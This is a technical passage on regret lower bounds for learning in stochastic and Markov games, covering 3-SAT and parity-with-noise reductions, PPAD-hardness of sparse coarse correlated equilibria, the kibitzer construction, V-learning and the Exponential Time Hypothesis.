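Hedge would eventually earn nearly as much per episode, on average, as the best of the 2^(2^20) lookup tables, because after each episode the learner can work out what every table would have earned. The logarithm of the number of tables is about 727,000, so Hedge's regret bound over K episodes is about √(363,000 · K), which drops below K only after about 363,000 episodes. The exponential lower bound is therefore close to what a learner with unlimited computing power can achieve in this game.

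This result is weaker evidence of a learner's failure than the other two, because the opponent's play has no pattern for the lookup table to capture. If the opponent played another 1,000 episodes, the table would earn about 500, like the learner.

Regret also depends on how one describes the opponent. Suppose the opponent tossed its coin at each step instead of writing a list in advance. Its policy would then be the same in every episode, every learner policy would have an expected reward of 1/2 against it, and external regret would be exactly zero. The learner could not tell this opponent from the original by playing them, yet its regret against the original is about 500. Regret compares policies against the opponent's policies, so the hindsight policy can exploit coin tosses made before the episode but not those made during it.

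### What the opponent and the benchmark each contribute

When the opponent has a memory, the difficulty comes from the opponent rather than the benchmark. Replacing the opponent with a fixed Markov one while keeping the benchmark turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. Allowing general policies in the benchmark changes nothing, because playing the code already earns the maximum reward of 1 in every episode.

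The opponent that draws one of H policies makes learning hard by hiding which one it drew. Kwon and colleagues prove that learning takes only polynomially many episodes if the agent finds out after each episode which set of rules was in force. The agent can then keep separate statistics for each set, so it no longer confuses a mistake under set 1 with a correct action under set 3.

In the game with the lists, the learner's large regret comes mostly from the choice of benchmark. A Markov policy cannot use the opening, so the best one plays the more common last action every time. It earns about 513 on average over 1,000 episodes, and measuring against it lowers the learner's regret from about 500 to about 13, although the opponent plays exactly as before. When the opponent's policies are revealed, Liu, Wang and Jin have algorithms whose regret grows like √K, either against the best Markov policy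 or, if the opponent uses only a small set of policies, against the best general policy. The exponential bound needs both a benchmark with a memory and an opponent with a very large number of policies. These algorithms save episodes but not computing time, which remains a separate obstacle.

In the first two constructions, unlike the third, the learner misses something it could have used. The code 3, 1, 4 would keep winning in later episodes, so a learner told the code would do better from then on.

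### Sublinear regret against which benchmark?

The lower bound of min{K, 2^H}/H applies to the model in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) even when the learner sees every action, because the model allows an opponent that draws one of H Markov policies at random before each episode. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes observed-action games as much easier than these theorems allow. It states that "sublinear external-regret guarantees have been well established" for them and contrasts them with hidden-action games, where external regret depends exponentially on H.

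Two earlier papers on games with observed actions use benchmarks other than the best fixed policy in hindsight. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, study a game without episodes and compare the learner's reward with the game's long-run average value. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, compare it with the minimax value in every episode, which is Nash-value regret. They suggest the best fixed policy in hindsight as a stronger benchmark for future work and expect it to require a modified algorithm. Their setting includes games with finitely many states and actions, so the 2022 theorems imply that no modification can achieve sublinear regret against that benchmark with polynomially many episodes.

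The benchmarks differ most in the games with the secret code, where the minimax value is 0, as in the simplified lock. A learner that earns nothing in a million episodes has no Nash-value regret, even though playing the code would have earned a total reward of a million against the opponent with a memory.

In an earlier paper (February 2026), the same four authors credit the two works only with regret bounds of order √K, without calling the regret external. The sentence in the November paper does not affect its main theorem, which concerns hidden actions and empirical Nash-value regret.

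## The computational barrier when the game is known

If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, a learner with enough computing power can keep its regret against the best Markov policy at order √K. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that a learner with limited computing power probably cannot, even when it knows in advance every transition probability, every reward, and the small set of Markov policies the opponent uses. The opponent draws one policy at random from this set before each episode and reveals it when the episode ends.

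Suppose an algorithm for this setting ran in time polynomial in S, A, H and K and had expected regret of at most poly(S, A, H) · K^(1−c), for some polynomial poly and constant c > 0. Then NP would be contained in BPP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check quickly. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

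The opponent in the proof gives each policy in the set the same probability. A learner that knew this could find the Markov policy with the highest average value against the set before the first episode. The theorem is about how hard that policy is to compute.

### A game built from a logical formula

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true (1) or false (0) for each variable makes every clause true. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses:

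- C₁: x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- C₂: (not x₁) or x₂ or (not x₃)
- C₃: (not x₁) or (not x₂) or x₃

In the corresponding game, the learner assigns a value to each variable in order. The opponent has one policy per clause and draws a clause at random before the episode. As soon as one of the learner's values makes that clause true, the game moves to a "satisfied" state and stays there. If none does, the game moves to a "failed" state after the last variable. The learner gets reward 1 at the last step if the game is in the satisfied state, and 0 otherwise.

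Each variable takes two steps, as in the simulation of a latent MDP. When the learner sets x₁ to 1, the game moves to the state (x₁, 1). The opponent then plays "satisfied" if that value makes its clause true and "continue" otherwise. Its policies are therefore Markov, it needs only two actions, and no step has more than three states.

| Clause drawn | Learner plays 1, 0, 1 | Learner plays 0, 1, 0 |
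|---|---|---|
| C₁ | satisfied at x₁, reward 1 | satisfied at x₂, reward 1 |
| C₂ | failed, reward 0 | satisfied at x₁, reward 1 |
| C₃ | satisfied at x₂, reward 1 | satisfied at x₁, reward 1 |
| Average reward | 2/3 | 1 |

A deterministic Markov policy in this game assigns a value to each variable, and its average reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment makes true. Some policy therefore earns 1 in every episode exactly when the formula has a solution. The construction comes from Steimle and co-authors, who used it to prove that finding the best Markov policy in a latent MDP is computationally hard.

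Backward induction, which solves an ordinary MDP quickly, fails here. It would start by choosing the best value for x₃, but that value depends on which clauses the learner's earlier choices have left unsatisfied. If the learner has played 1, 0, only C₂ remains, and x₃ must be 0. If it has played 1, 1, only C₃ remains, and x₃ must be 1. The best action in a state of an ordinary MDP does not depend on how the agent got there, but in this game the learner's earlier choices determine which of the opponent's policies it can still be facing. Liu, Wang and Jin conclude that algorithms in the style of value iteration or Q-learning, which build the value of each state from the values of the next ones, are unlikely to achieve low regret unless they solve NP-hard problems along the way.

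Memory does not help either, because reaching x₃ shows only that the learner's earlier values have not satisfied the clause. Even a general policy therefore follows a single sequence of values, or a random mixture of such sequences, until the game reaches the satisfied state.

The proof printed in the paper has a gap because it gives each variable only one step and lets the opponent's action be the number of the clause. The learner sees this action after the first step, so a learner with memory could look up the clause and satisfy it with a later variable. It would then win every episode even if the formula had no solution. Using two steps per variable closes the gap, so the theorem still holds.

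The timing of the opponent's disclosure matters for the same reason. If it announced the clause before the episode instead of after it, the learner would face one ordinary MDP per clause and could solve each separately.

### From low regret to an answer

We could use a low-regret algorithm for this game to decide whether a formula has a solution by running it for K episodes against the random opponent and adding up its rewards. If the formula has a solution, the best policy earns K, so the algorithm earns K minus its regret. If it has no solution, every assignment leaves at least one of the m clauses false, so no learner can average more than 1 − 1/m per episode.

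With m = 100 clauses and K = 4,000,000 episodes, a learner's expected total reward is at most 3,960,000 if the formula has no solution. If the formula has a solution and the algorithm's regret is at most K/(4m) = 10,000, the expected total is at least 3,990,000. The probability that the total differs from its expectation by more than 5√K = 10,000 is below 1%, so the answer is "yes" if the total exceeds 3,980,000 and "no" otherwise. A regret bound of poly(S, A, H) · K^(1−c) falls below K/(4m) once K reaches some polynomial in the size of the formula, so the whole procedure would take polynomial time.

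The theorem concerns learners that must do well within a polynomial number of episodes. If K exceeds the number of assignments, which is about 1.1 quadrillion for 50 variables, an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in K can check them all.

### Learning parity with noise

The 3-SAT proof needs an opponent that happens to hold a difficult formula. Another group of proofs, based on the problem of learning parity with noise, needs only an opponent that can toss coins and remember a short secret.

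The parity of a string of bits on a set of positions is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at those positions, and 0 otherwise. In the learning problem, the learner must predict the parity of new strings on a fixed, secret set of positions. It receives examples, each consisting of a random string of n bits and a label. The label is the string's parity on the secret set, flipped with probability α < 1/2.

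Suppose n = 5 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4. The string 11010 has ones at secret positions 1 and 4, so its parity is 0. The string 01101 has a one at only one secret position, 3, so its parity is 1. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in five unknown bits, which indicate whether each position is secret. Elimination can usually solve for these bits from a handful of examples.

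Elimination adds noisy equations together, so their errors accumulate. If α = 0.1, a single equation is right 90% of the time, the sum of five is right 66% of the time, and the sum of 50 is right about 50.0007% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

The examples still contain enough information to identify the secret. With n = 50 and 1,000 examples, the secret set agrees with about 900 of the labels, while any other set agrees with about 500. The chance that any of the roughly 2^50 other sets agrees with at least 700 is negligible. A learner with unlimited computing power could find the secret by checking every set, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) lists secret-key encryption and message authentication among the cryptographic tools that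 rely on the problem being hard.

### A parity hidden in the transitions

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) connects this problem to decision processes through a repeated shortest-path problem. In each episode an adversary presents a layered network, the learner picks a path through it, and the adversary then reveals the edge costs. In the hard case, the network's connections encode a string of bits, and the two nodes in each layer stand for a running parity of 0 or 1. The costs of the final edges encode the label, and the learner must reach the matching node before seeing that label. A polynomial-time algorithm with regret at most poly(n) · K^(1−δ), for some δ > 0, would learn parities even with arbitrary labels, not just noisy ones. The paper notes that an earlier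 claim of hardness for adversarial MDPs contained an error and has been retracted.

The adversary in this proof must control both the network and the costs, because efficient algorithms exist if either is random, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note. The 3-SAT game is hard even though its rewards never change, because the learner does not see the clause before the episode, whereas in the shortest-path problem it sees the network before choosing a path. The 3-SAT game would be easy if the learner saw the clause first.

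*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) turns the parity problem into a stochastic game with two states per step, two actions for each player, and deterministic transitions and rewards. The state is a running parity, which starts at 0. At step i the opponent plays the i-th bit of a string, and the learner plays 1 to count that bit or 0 to skip it. The parity flips if both play 1 and otherwise stays the same. (The printed transition table has two entries swapped in one row, but the proof needs this rule.) At the last step the opponent plays the label, and the learner gets reward 1 if the label equals the running parity.

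The table follows the string 11010 from the example above, whose correct label is 0. One learner counts the secret positions 1, 3 and 4, and the other counts only positions 1 and 3.

| Step | Opponent plays | Counts 1, 3, 4: action | Parity after step | Counts 1, 3: action | Parity after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
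| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 (label) | | reward 1 | | reward 0 |

The learner that counts the secret positions earns 1 − α per episode on average. The other learner averages exactly 1/2, because the parities on two different sets disagree for half of all strings. A learner with four of the five choices right therefore earns no more on average than one with all five wrong, so a learner that changes one choice at a time gets no sign that it is getting closer.

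Before each episode, the opponent writes down a random string and its noisy label, then plays them in order. Its policy is Markov and never reacts to the learner. Bai and colleagues even let the learner see the whole string before the episode starts. After the episode, the learner has seen all the opponent's actions, so it can calculate what every policy would have earned. With n = 50 and α = 0.1, Hedge over all 2^50 sets, if a computer could run it, would earn at most about 416 less than the policy that uses the secret set over 10,000 episodes, while a learner that guesses would earn about 4,000 less.

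Bai and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of at most poly(S, H, A, B) · K^(1−δ) in this game could be used to learn parity with noise. After enough episodes, the policy from a randomly chosen episode earns, on average, almost as much as the best policy, and the final state it reaches is a prediction of the parity. If the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best, the prediction is wrong for at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2α) of all strings, which is 5% when α = 0.1 and ε = 0.04. They credit Goran Radanovic and co-authors with first showing, in 2019, that sublinear regret against adversarial opponents is computationally hard in stochastic games.

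The same opponent can also follow a single general policy in every episode, tossing a coin for each bit, remembering the results, and computing the noisy label at the end. Finding a best reply to one fixed opponent with a memory is therefore as hard as learning parity with noise. The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game in self-play, so in the worst case, replying well to one particular opponent is harder than finding an equilibrium. The result also rules out finding the equilibrium by giving each player a polynomial-time algorithm with low regret against every opponent.

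### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Both barriers depend on unproven assumptions, and a related assumption fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that solves k-SAT, the version with k variables per clause, for every fixed k. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, its running time is

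2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

times a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

This running time is far from polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n when n = 65,536 and falls to half of n only when n = 2^256. Whether P equals NP and whether BPP contains NP both remain open. The theorem of Liu, Wang and Jin therefore still holds as stated, and a polynomial-time learner with low regret would imply that BPP contains NP.

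The argument for a stronger reading of the theorem no longer works. Because a formula with n variables becomes a game of 2n + 1 steps, that reading held that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a learner with low regret within polynomially many episodes needs computing time exponential in H. This conclusion is also false for games built from formulas that have a solution, because the learner can run the new algorithm repeatedly, fixing one variable at a time, until it has a policy that always wins.

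The refutation does not give a similar speedup for every game. One could translate the search for the best Markov policy into 3-SAT, but the translation may add so many variables that the speedup disappears. Computational Complexity gives the same reason why the new algorithm does not speed up the Traveling Salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n time.

Parity learning can be done in subexponential time, so it never had an exponential-time barrier of this kind. Kothari and colleagues report that the two best algorithms are more than 20 years old. One takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) and needs about as many examples. The other takes time 2^(O(n/log log n)) but needs only slightly more than n examples.

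The faster algorithm limits the damage from noise by adding few equations together. It divides the n positions into blocks and groups the examples whose strings match on the last block. It then adds one example in each group to the others in that group, which turns the block into zeros. Repeating this for the other blocks produces equations for a single secret bit, each the sum of at most about √n examples. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, a sum of ten examples gives the right bit about 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many such sums recovers it. Finding enough matches takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples, and each episode of the parity game supplies one, so a learner using this method would need that many episodes.

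The new 3-SAT algorithm does not appear to help with parity either. Each noisy equation involves about n/2 of the unknown bits, and writing it as short clauses requires extra variables, their number proportional to n. With at least n examples, the formula has on the order of n² variables, and running the algorithm on it takes longer than trying all 2^n sets.

The assumption that parity learning is hard is stronger than the assumption that BPP does not contain NP. If BPP contained NP, parity learning would also be easy, because a computer can quickly check how many labels a proposed set explains. If someone found a fast algorithm for parity, the results of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues and Bai and colleagues would no longer apply, but the 3-SAT theorem would be unaffected. Neither discovery would change the statistical lower bounds for hidden actions and unrevealed policies.

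## Why general-sum games stay hard when all players use the same algorithm

The lower bounds so far rely on opponents that hold secret codes or logical formulas, which a learning algorithm has no reason to produce. To reach an equilibrium, each player needs low regret only against the other players, and if they all run the same algorithm, none will play like those opponents. In matrix games, this restriction allows lower regret. Hedge's regret grows like √K against arbitrary opponents, while newer algorithms that Foster and colleagues cite have regret that grows only like a power of log K when every player runs them.

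In 2022, Erez and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for stochastic games that gives each player sublinear regret against Markov policies when all players run it independently. Foster and colleagues proved three negative results for regret against general policies.

| Players | Policies they play | Game known in advance? | Assumption | What the theorem excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Markov | yes | PPAD ≠ P | sublinear regret for both players in polynomial time |
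| 3 | general | yes | PPAD is not inside RP | sublinear regret for all three players in polynomial time |
| m | general | no | none | sublinear regret for all players in fewer than 2^(cm) episodes, for some constant c > 0 |

PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium. Here, P is the class of search problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and RP is the class that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

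Regret against general policies can be large even when regret against Markov policies is zero. In the earlier game where the opponent plays heads twice or tails twice, a learner that follows any one Markov policy for K episodes has no regret against Markov policies but regret K/2 against general ones. Foster and colleagues make the same point with a similar two-step game.

### A mixture of few independent policies

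Players that learn independently also randomize independently, so their joint policy in each episode is a product policy, which consists of one policy per player with no shared randomness. If every player has low regret over K episodes, the uniform mixture of the K product policies is an approximate CCE, as in matrix games. Foster and colleagues call the task of finding such a mixture SparseCCE, and they prove their theorems about this task instead of about learning.

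The traffic light from the introduction to CCEs is a mixture of two product policies, "go, stop" and "stop, go". A mixture of only one product policy is a CCE exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Every stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies, and players who use it in all K episodes have no regret. So a sparse CCE always exists, but it is hard to find.

In a matrix game with A actions per player, Hedge finds an ε-approximate CCE that is a mixture of about ln A/(2ε²) product policies. In a stochastic game, polynomial-time algorithms can find a CCE if it is allowed to be a mixture of very many product policies. The theorems concern stochastic games in which the mixture must be small.

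SparseCCE does not limit information or communication, so a single program may read the full description of the game, choose the policies of all the players and compare them before anyone plays. If this program cannot find a sparse CCE efficiently, neither can independent learners. The theorems therefore also apply to a central controller, as long as the players it controls randomise independently within each episode.

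Researchers have since asked how small the mixture can be in matrix games. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) gives the first computational lower bounds for low-regret learning in these games that grow with game size. It leaves open how hard it is to find a CCE that mixes just two product distributions. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) studies correlated equilibria, in which players must also have no reason to deviate after seeing their own part of the draw. It gives evidence that sparse correlated equilibria are hard to find by proving lower bounds against sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of methods. These bounds do not rule out efficient algorithms of other kinds.

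### Problems that always have a solution

The 3-SAT proof showed that a fast learner could answer an NP-hard yes-or-no question. That approach does not suit Nash equilibria because, as Papadimitriou and his co-authors point out, NP-hardness does not apply to problems in which every instance has a solution. Nash's theorem guarantees that every matrix game has an equilibrium, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes.

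PPAD covers problems of this kind, and its standard example is End of the Line. The problem has 2^n nodes arranged in chains, each node named by a string of n bits. Two circuits compute each node's successor and predecessor, if they exist. The node 00…0 has a successor but no predecessor, and the task is to find any other node where a chain starts or stops. For n = 3, if the chain runs from 000 to 101 to 011 and stops, 011 is a solution.

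A solution always exists because the chain from 00…0 can't run forever, since there are finitely many nodes, and can't loop back on itself, since each node has at most one predecessor and 00…0 has none. But for n = 100 the chain may contain about 10^30 nodes, and a computer that visits a billion nodes per second would take about 40 trillion years to follow it to the end. PPAD consists of the search problems with guaranteed solutions that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into End of the Line.

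Papadimitriou and his co-authors showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that this holds even with two players and an allowed error of 1 over a polynomial in the number of actions. If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such approximate equilibria in every two-player game. Linear programming can, however, solve two-player zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time.

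PPAD ≠ P is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for NP would also solve the end-of-the-line problem. Part of the evidence for PPAD ≠ P comes from cryptography. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD.

### Repeating a matrix game within an episode

Foster and colleagues show that a fast method for finding a sparse CCE of a stochastic game would also give a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. From a two-player matrix game G with A actions per player, they build a stochastic game in which the players play G for N rounds in every episode. After each round, the state shows both players the actions they just played. Actions at this extra step have no effect, and the game then returns to its usual state. The stochastic game has A² + 1 states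 and 2N steps.

The extra step separates Markov policies from general ones, which can remember earlier rounds. A Markov policy cannot react to those rounds because every round starts in the same state.

Suppose the matrix game is matching pennies, where both players pick heads or tails, the matcher earns 1 if the picks agree, and the mismatcher earns 1 if they differ. In a single round, choosing one of the four pairs of picks uniformly at random is a CCE, because each player wins half the time and could do no better by committing to heads or to tails. None of the four pairs is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would do better by switching.

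Now suppose an episode has 100 rounds, and the players draw one of the four pairs before the episode and repeat it in every round. The matcher still earns 50 on average. If it copied the mismatcher's previous pick, it would win half the time in round 1 and every time from round 2 on, for an average of 99.5. The mixture is no longer a CCE, because a player with memory can work out which pair the players drew.

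In general, the K product policies may be random and may change from round to round. A deviating player knows all K policies but not which one is in use. It predicts the opponent's next action with Vovk's aggregating algorithm, a relative of Hedge. All K policies start with equal weight. After each round, the player multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the opponent's action. The prediction is the weighted average of the K policies, and the player plays its best reply to it.

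For example, suppose the opponent plays heads with probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.5 under the other. After heads, heads, tails, the candidates' weights are 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081 and 0.5³ = 0.125. The predicted probability of heads in the next round is 0.66.

The player need not identify the opponent's policy. If two policies on the list are identical, no amount of data can tell them apart, but they give the same prediction. Summed over N rounds, the expected total variation distance between the prediction and the opponent's true distribution is at most √(N ln K). Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

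With N = 10,000 rounds and K = 1,000,000 policies, the total prediction error is at most 372, or 0.037 per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a best reply to a prediction that is off by d earns at most 2d less than a best reply to the truth. The deviating player therefore loses at most 0.075 per round on average from its prediction errors.

Suppose that in every round of every policy on the list, at least one of the two players could gain more than 0.2 by switching to another action. If each player separately tries the deviation above, their gains add up to more than 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 per round. At least one player therefore gains more than 0.025 per round, so the mixture is not a 0.025-approximate CCE.

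Conversely, every 0.025-approximate CCE of this form contains a round in which one of the policies plays a 0.2-approximate Nash equilibrium of G. A computer can find it by checking all 10 billion combinations of policy and round, and each check only requires computing the players' best replies. A polynomial-time algorithm for sparse CCEs would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria. The argument works for every matrix game, not only for zero-sum games like matching pennies, whose equilibria are easy to find.

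The argument fails once the list is so long that the predictions are poor, which in this example happens when K exceeds about 7 × 10^10. This limit grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and with 100,000 rounds it is about 10^108. The theorem is therefore consistent with the guarantee for Hedge over all policies, which requires exponentially many episodes and exponential computing time.

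### Why general policies need a third player

The two-player proof breaks down if the players' own policies may use memory, because each player can then punish the other for deviating. Suppose an episode of matching pennies has 100 rounds. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, and the mismatcher repeats heads, tails, tails, heads. The matcher wins every odd round and the mismatcher every even one, so each earns 50. If either departs from its sequence, the other chooses by a fair coin toss in every remaining round.

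If a player departs from its script in a round it would have lost, it wins that round and then averages 1/2 per round for the rest of the episode. It gains at most 1 over the whole episode, or 0.01 per round. The two scripts with their threats therefore form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, which can be described by a mixture of one product policy. But in every round the loser could gain 1 by switching its action, so the play in each round is not a Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, and checking the rounds would not find one.

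Game theorists know such arrangements from the folk theorem, which shows that repeated games have many equilibria that a single round lacks. With two players, these arrangements also make equilibria easier to find. Foster and colleagues cite Littman and Stone's polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of infinitely repeated two-player games, and say that it extends to a finite number of rounds. Foster and colleagues' own method therefore cannot settle the case of two players with general policies, which they left open.

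With three players, threats no longer help. Foster and colleagues use a 2008 construction by Borgs and co-authors that adds a third player to G, called the "kibitzer" (an onlooker who offers advice). In each round, players 1 and 2 choose actions in G, and the kibitzer names one of them and an action that this player should have chosen. The kibitzer's reward is what the named player would have gained in G by following the advice. The named player gets the negative of that amount, and the other player gets 0.

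If the matcher plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails, the kibitzer can advise the matcher to play tails. The matcher would have earned 1 instead of 0 by doing so, so the kibitzer gets 1 and the matcher gets −1. If players 1 and 2 both toss fair coins, any advice earns the kibitzer 0 on average. More generally, some advice earns the kibitzer a positive average reward unless players 1 and 2 are playing a Nash equilibrium of G. They can therefore punish the kibitzer down to zero only by playing such an equilibrium, which is what the reduction is meant to find.

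The proof applies the prediction argument to each player in turn:

1. Player 1 can predict what player 2 will do and play a best reply in G, and player 2 can do the same. No advice improves on a best reply, so each can secure a reward of about 0. In an approximate CCE, each must therefore already earn at least about 0, or it would deviate.
2. The three rewards add up to 0, so the kibitzer earns at most about 0. By the definition of a CCE, it would not earn much more by deviating either.
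3. One possible deviation for the kibitzer is to predict both players and give the most valuable advice against the prediction. Since this also earns little, there must be rounds in which even the best advice is worth almost nothing. In such a round, the predicted pair of action distributions is an approximate Nash equilibrium of G.

Because the policies now depend on history, a computer has to find this round by simulating an episode in which the kibitzer deviates, instead of reading through a list. It stops when the best advice would gain almost nothing. Each simulation succeeds with probability at least 1/3, and repeating it makes failure unlikely. Because this search is randomized, the theorem assumes that PPAD is not contained in RP, which is slightly stronger than assuming PPAD ≠ P.

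The theorem also requires that a polynomial-size circuit can compute each policy, since a table with an entry for every history would be exponentially long. Foster and colleagues note that essentially all history-dependent policies researchers use meet this condition.

### Many players in an unknown game

The theorem without a complexity assumption bounds the number of queries an algorithm needs, rather than its computing time. The algorithm does not know the game but may query any step, state and joint action, and it receives the exact rewards and transition probabilities, which is more than players could learn from an episode. For games with m + 1 players, Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cm) queries to produce a sequence of K product policies with regret below a small constant times K/m for every player, unless K is exponential in m.

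The proof uses the kibitzer again, this time with m advised players. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that finding a Nash equilibrium of an m-player game to within some constant accuracy requires a number of questions about its payoffs that grows exponentially with m, even if each player has only two actions. With 30 players, such a game has about a billion joint actions, and choosing the questions cleverly doesn't avoid the exponential growth. Each question about the stochastic game can be answered with at most two questions about the matrix game, so an algorithm that needed few questions about the stochastic game would contradict Rubinstein's theorem.

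This game has only one state, and its length and the number of actions per player are polynomial in m. The players still need to know what the others did, but recording every joint action in the state would require exponentially many states. Foster and colleagues instead encode the joint action in the last digits of each reward, where it has almost no effect on the total reward.

Exponentially many queries are needed, and each step of an episode yields the answer to at most one, so a game of polynomial length takes exponentially many episodes. In a matrix game, by contrast, a player that sees only its own payoff can keep its regret at about √(AK), regardless of the number of other players.

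With a fixed number of players, there is no such statistical barrier, because the game has only polynomially many parameters. The players can estimate them all, compute a Nash equilibrium if they have unlimited computing power, and play it from then on. In the lock of Tian and colleagues, a learner facing a single opponent needs a number of episodes exponential in H, but that opponent does not cooperate.

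### Shared coins and V-learning

The two-player theorem settles a question that earlier work left open about V-learning, a polynomial-time algorithm with two phases. The players first learn independently for K episodes, each with its own Markov policies, and then combine their records into one CCE. The question was whether the policies from the independent phase already have low regret. If they guaranteed each player sublinear regret in every game, V-learning would find a sparse CCE in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out unless PPAD = P.

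V-learning's final output is still a valid approximate CCE, even against general deviations. Foster and colleagues show that one can write it as a weighted mixture of at most K^(KHS+1) product policies, a bound with about 150,000 digits when K = 1,000, H = 10 and S = 5. The theorem doesn't apply to the output because the mixture may be this large.

To play such a mixture, the players must all draw the same component in each episode, so they need random bits that everyone can see. With these shared bits, they can easily get sublinear regret by running V-learning for M episodes and then playing its output for the remaining K − M. Leaving aside factors that don't depend on K, the learning phase adds at most about M to the regret, and each later episode adds about 1/√M. The two phases contribute about equally when M = K^(2/3). With a million episodes, the players learn for 10,000, and each phase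 adds about 10,000 to the regret, or 1% of K.

This works because the shared draw is part of the joint policy, so a deviating player must choose one policy against the whole mixture. If one instead measured regret against the particular product policies that the players drew, those K policies would again be a sparse mixture, and the theorem for three players would apply. Regret in the coin-tossing game of Liu, Wang and Jin likewise depended on whether the opponent tossed its coins before or during the episode.

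Foster and colleagues do not regard shared randomness as a solution to the original problem. With it, players can turn any algorithm that computes an equilibrium into a low-regret algorithm with little overhead, so the problem is no longer specific to independent learning. Players without shared randomness cannot use this conversion.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD

The theorem for two players rules out efficient algorithms whose error ε shrinks as the game grows. It is less informative for a fixed ε such as 0.01, because approximate Nash equilibria are easier to find at fixed accuracy. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds them in time n^(O(log n)) for two players with n actions each. This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, so a proof that the fixed-accuracy problem is as hard as every problem in PPAD is unlikely.

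To cover fixed accuracy, Foster and colleagues add a stronger assumption. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that End of the Line needs time 2^(Ω̃(n)) when the two circuits have about n gates. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a power of log n. Rubinstein named the conjecture the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD and proved that, if it is true, finding Nash equilibria to some constant accuracy takes time

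n^((log n)^(1−o(1))),

where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as n grows. The algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is then almost the best possible.

The corollary of Foster and colleagues concerns two-player stochastic games and product Markov policies. Let M be the size of the game, roughly the largest of S, A and H. There is a constant ε > 0 such that an algorithm would refute the hypothesis if it found an ε-approximate CCE with M^(o(log M)) policies in time M^(o(log M)). Rubinstein's theorem supports a slightly weaker statement, in which the exponent is (log M)^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0. Both versions cover running times and numbers of episodes that include some that grow faster than any polynomial.

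The hypothesis refuted in October 2026 was a different one with a similar name, about 3-SAT. The new 3-SAT algorithm also applies to End of the Line, because a 3-SAT formula can describe the solutions of an instance with n gates using O(n) variables. It therefore solves such an instance in time 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))). This does not contradict the conjecture of Babichenko and colleagues, because the saving in the exponent is less than a factor of log n, and the tilde in its bound allows for such factors.

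*Smooth Nash Equilibria* states the hypothesis without the tilde, as 2^(Ω(n)). If n stands for the number of gates, the new algorithm contradicts that version, but the corollary does not depend on that version. Rubinstein's theorem, as stated in the lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), is that an algorithm that found Nash equilibria to a small constant accuracy substantially faster than n^(O(log n)) would imply that End of the Line can be solved in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) for some δ > 0. For large n, the new algorithm is still much slower than that bound.

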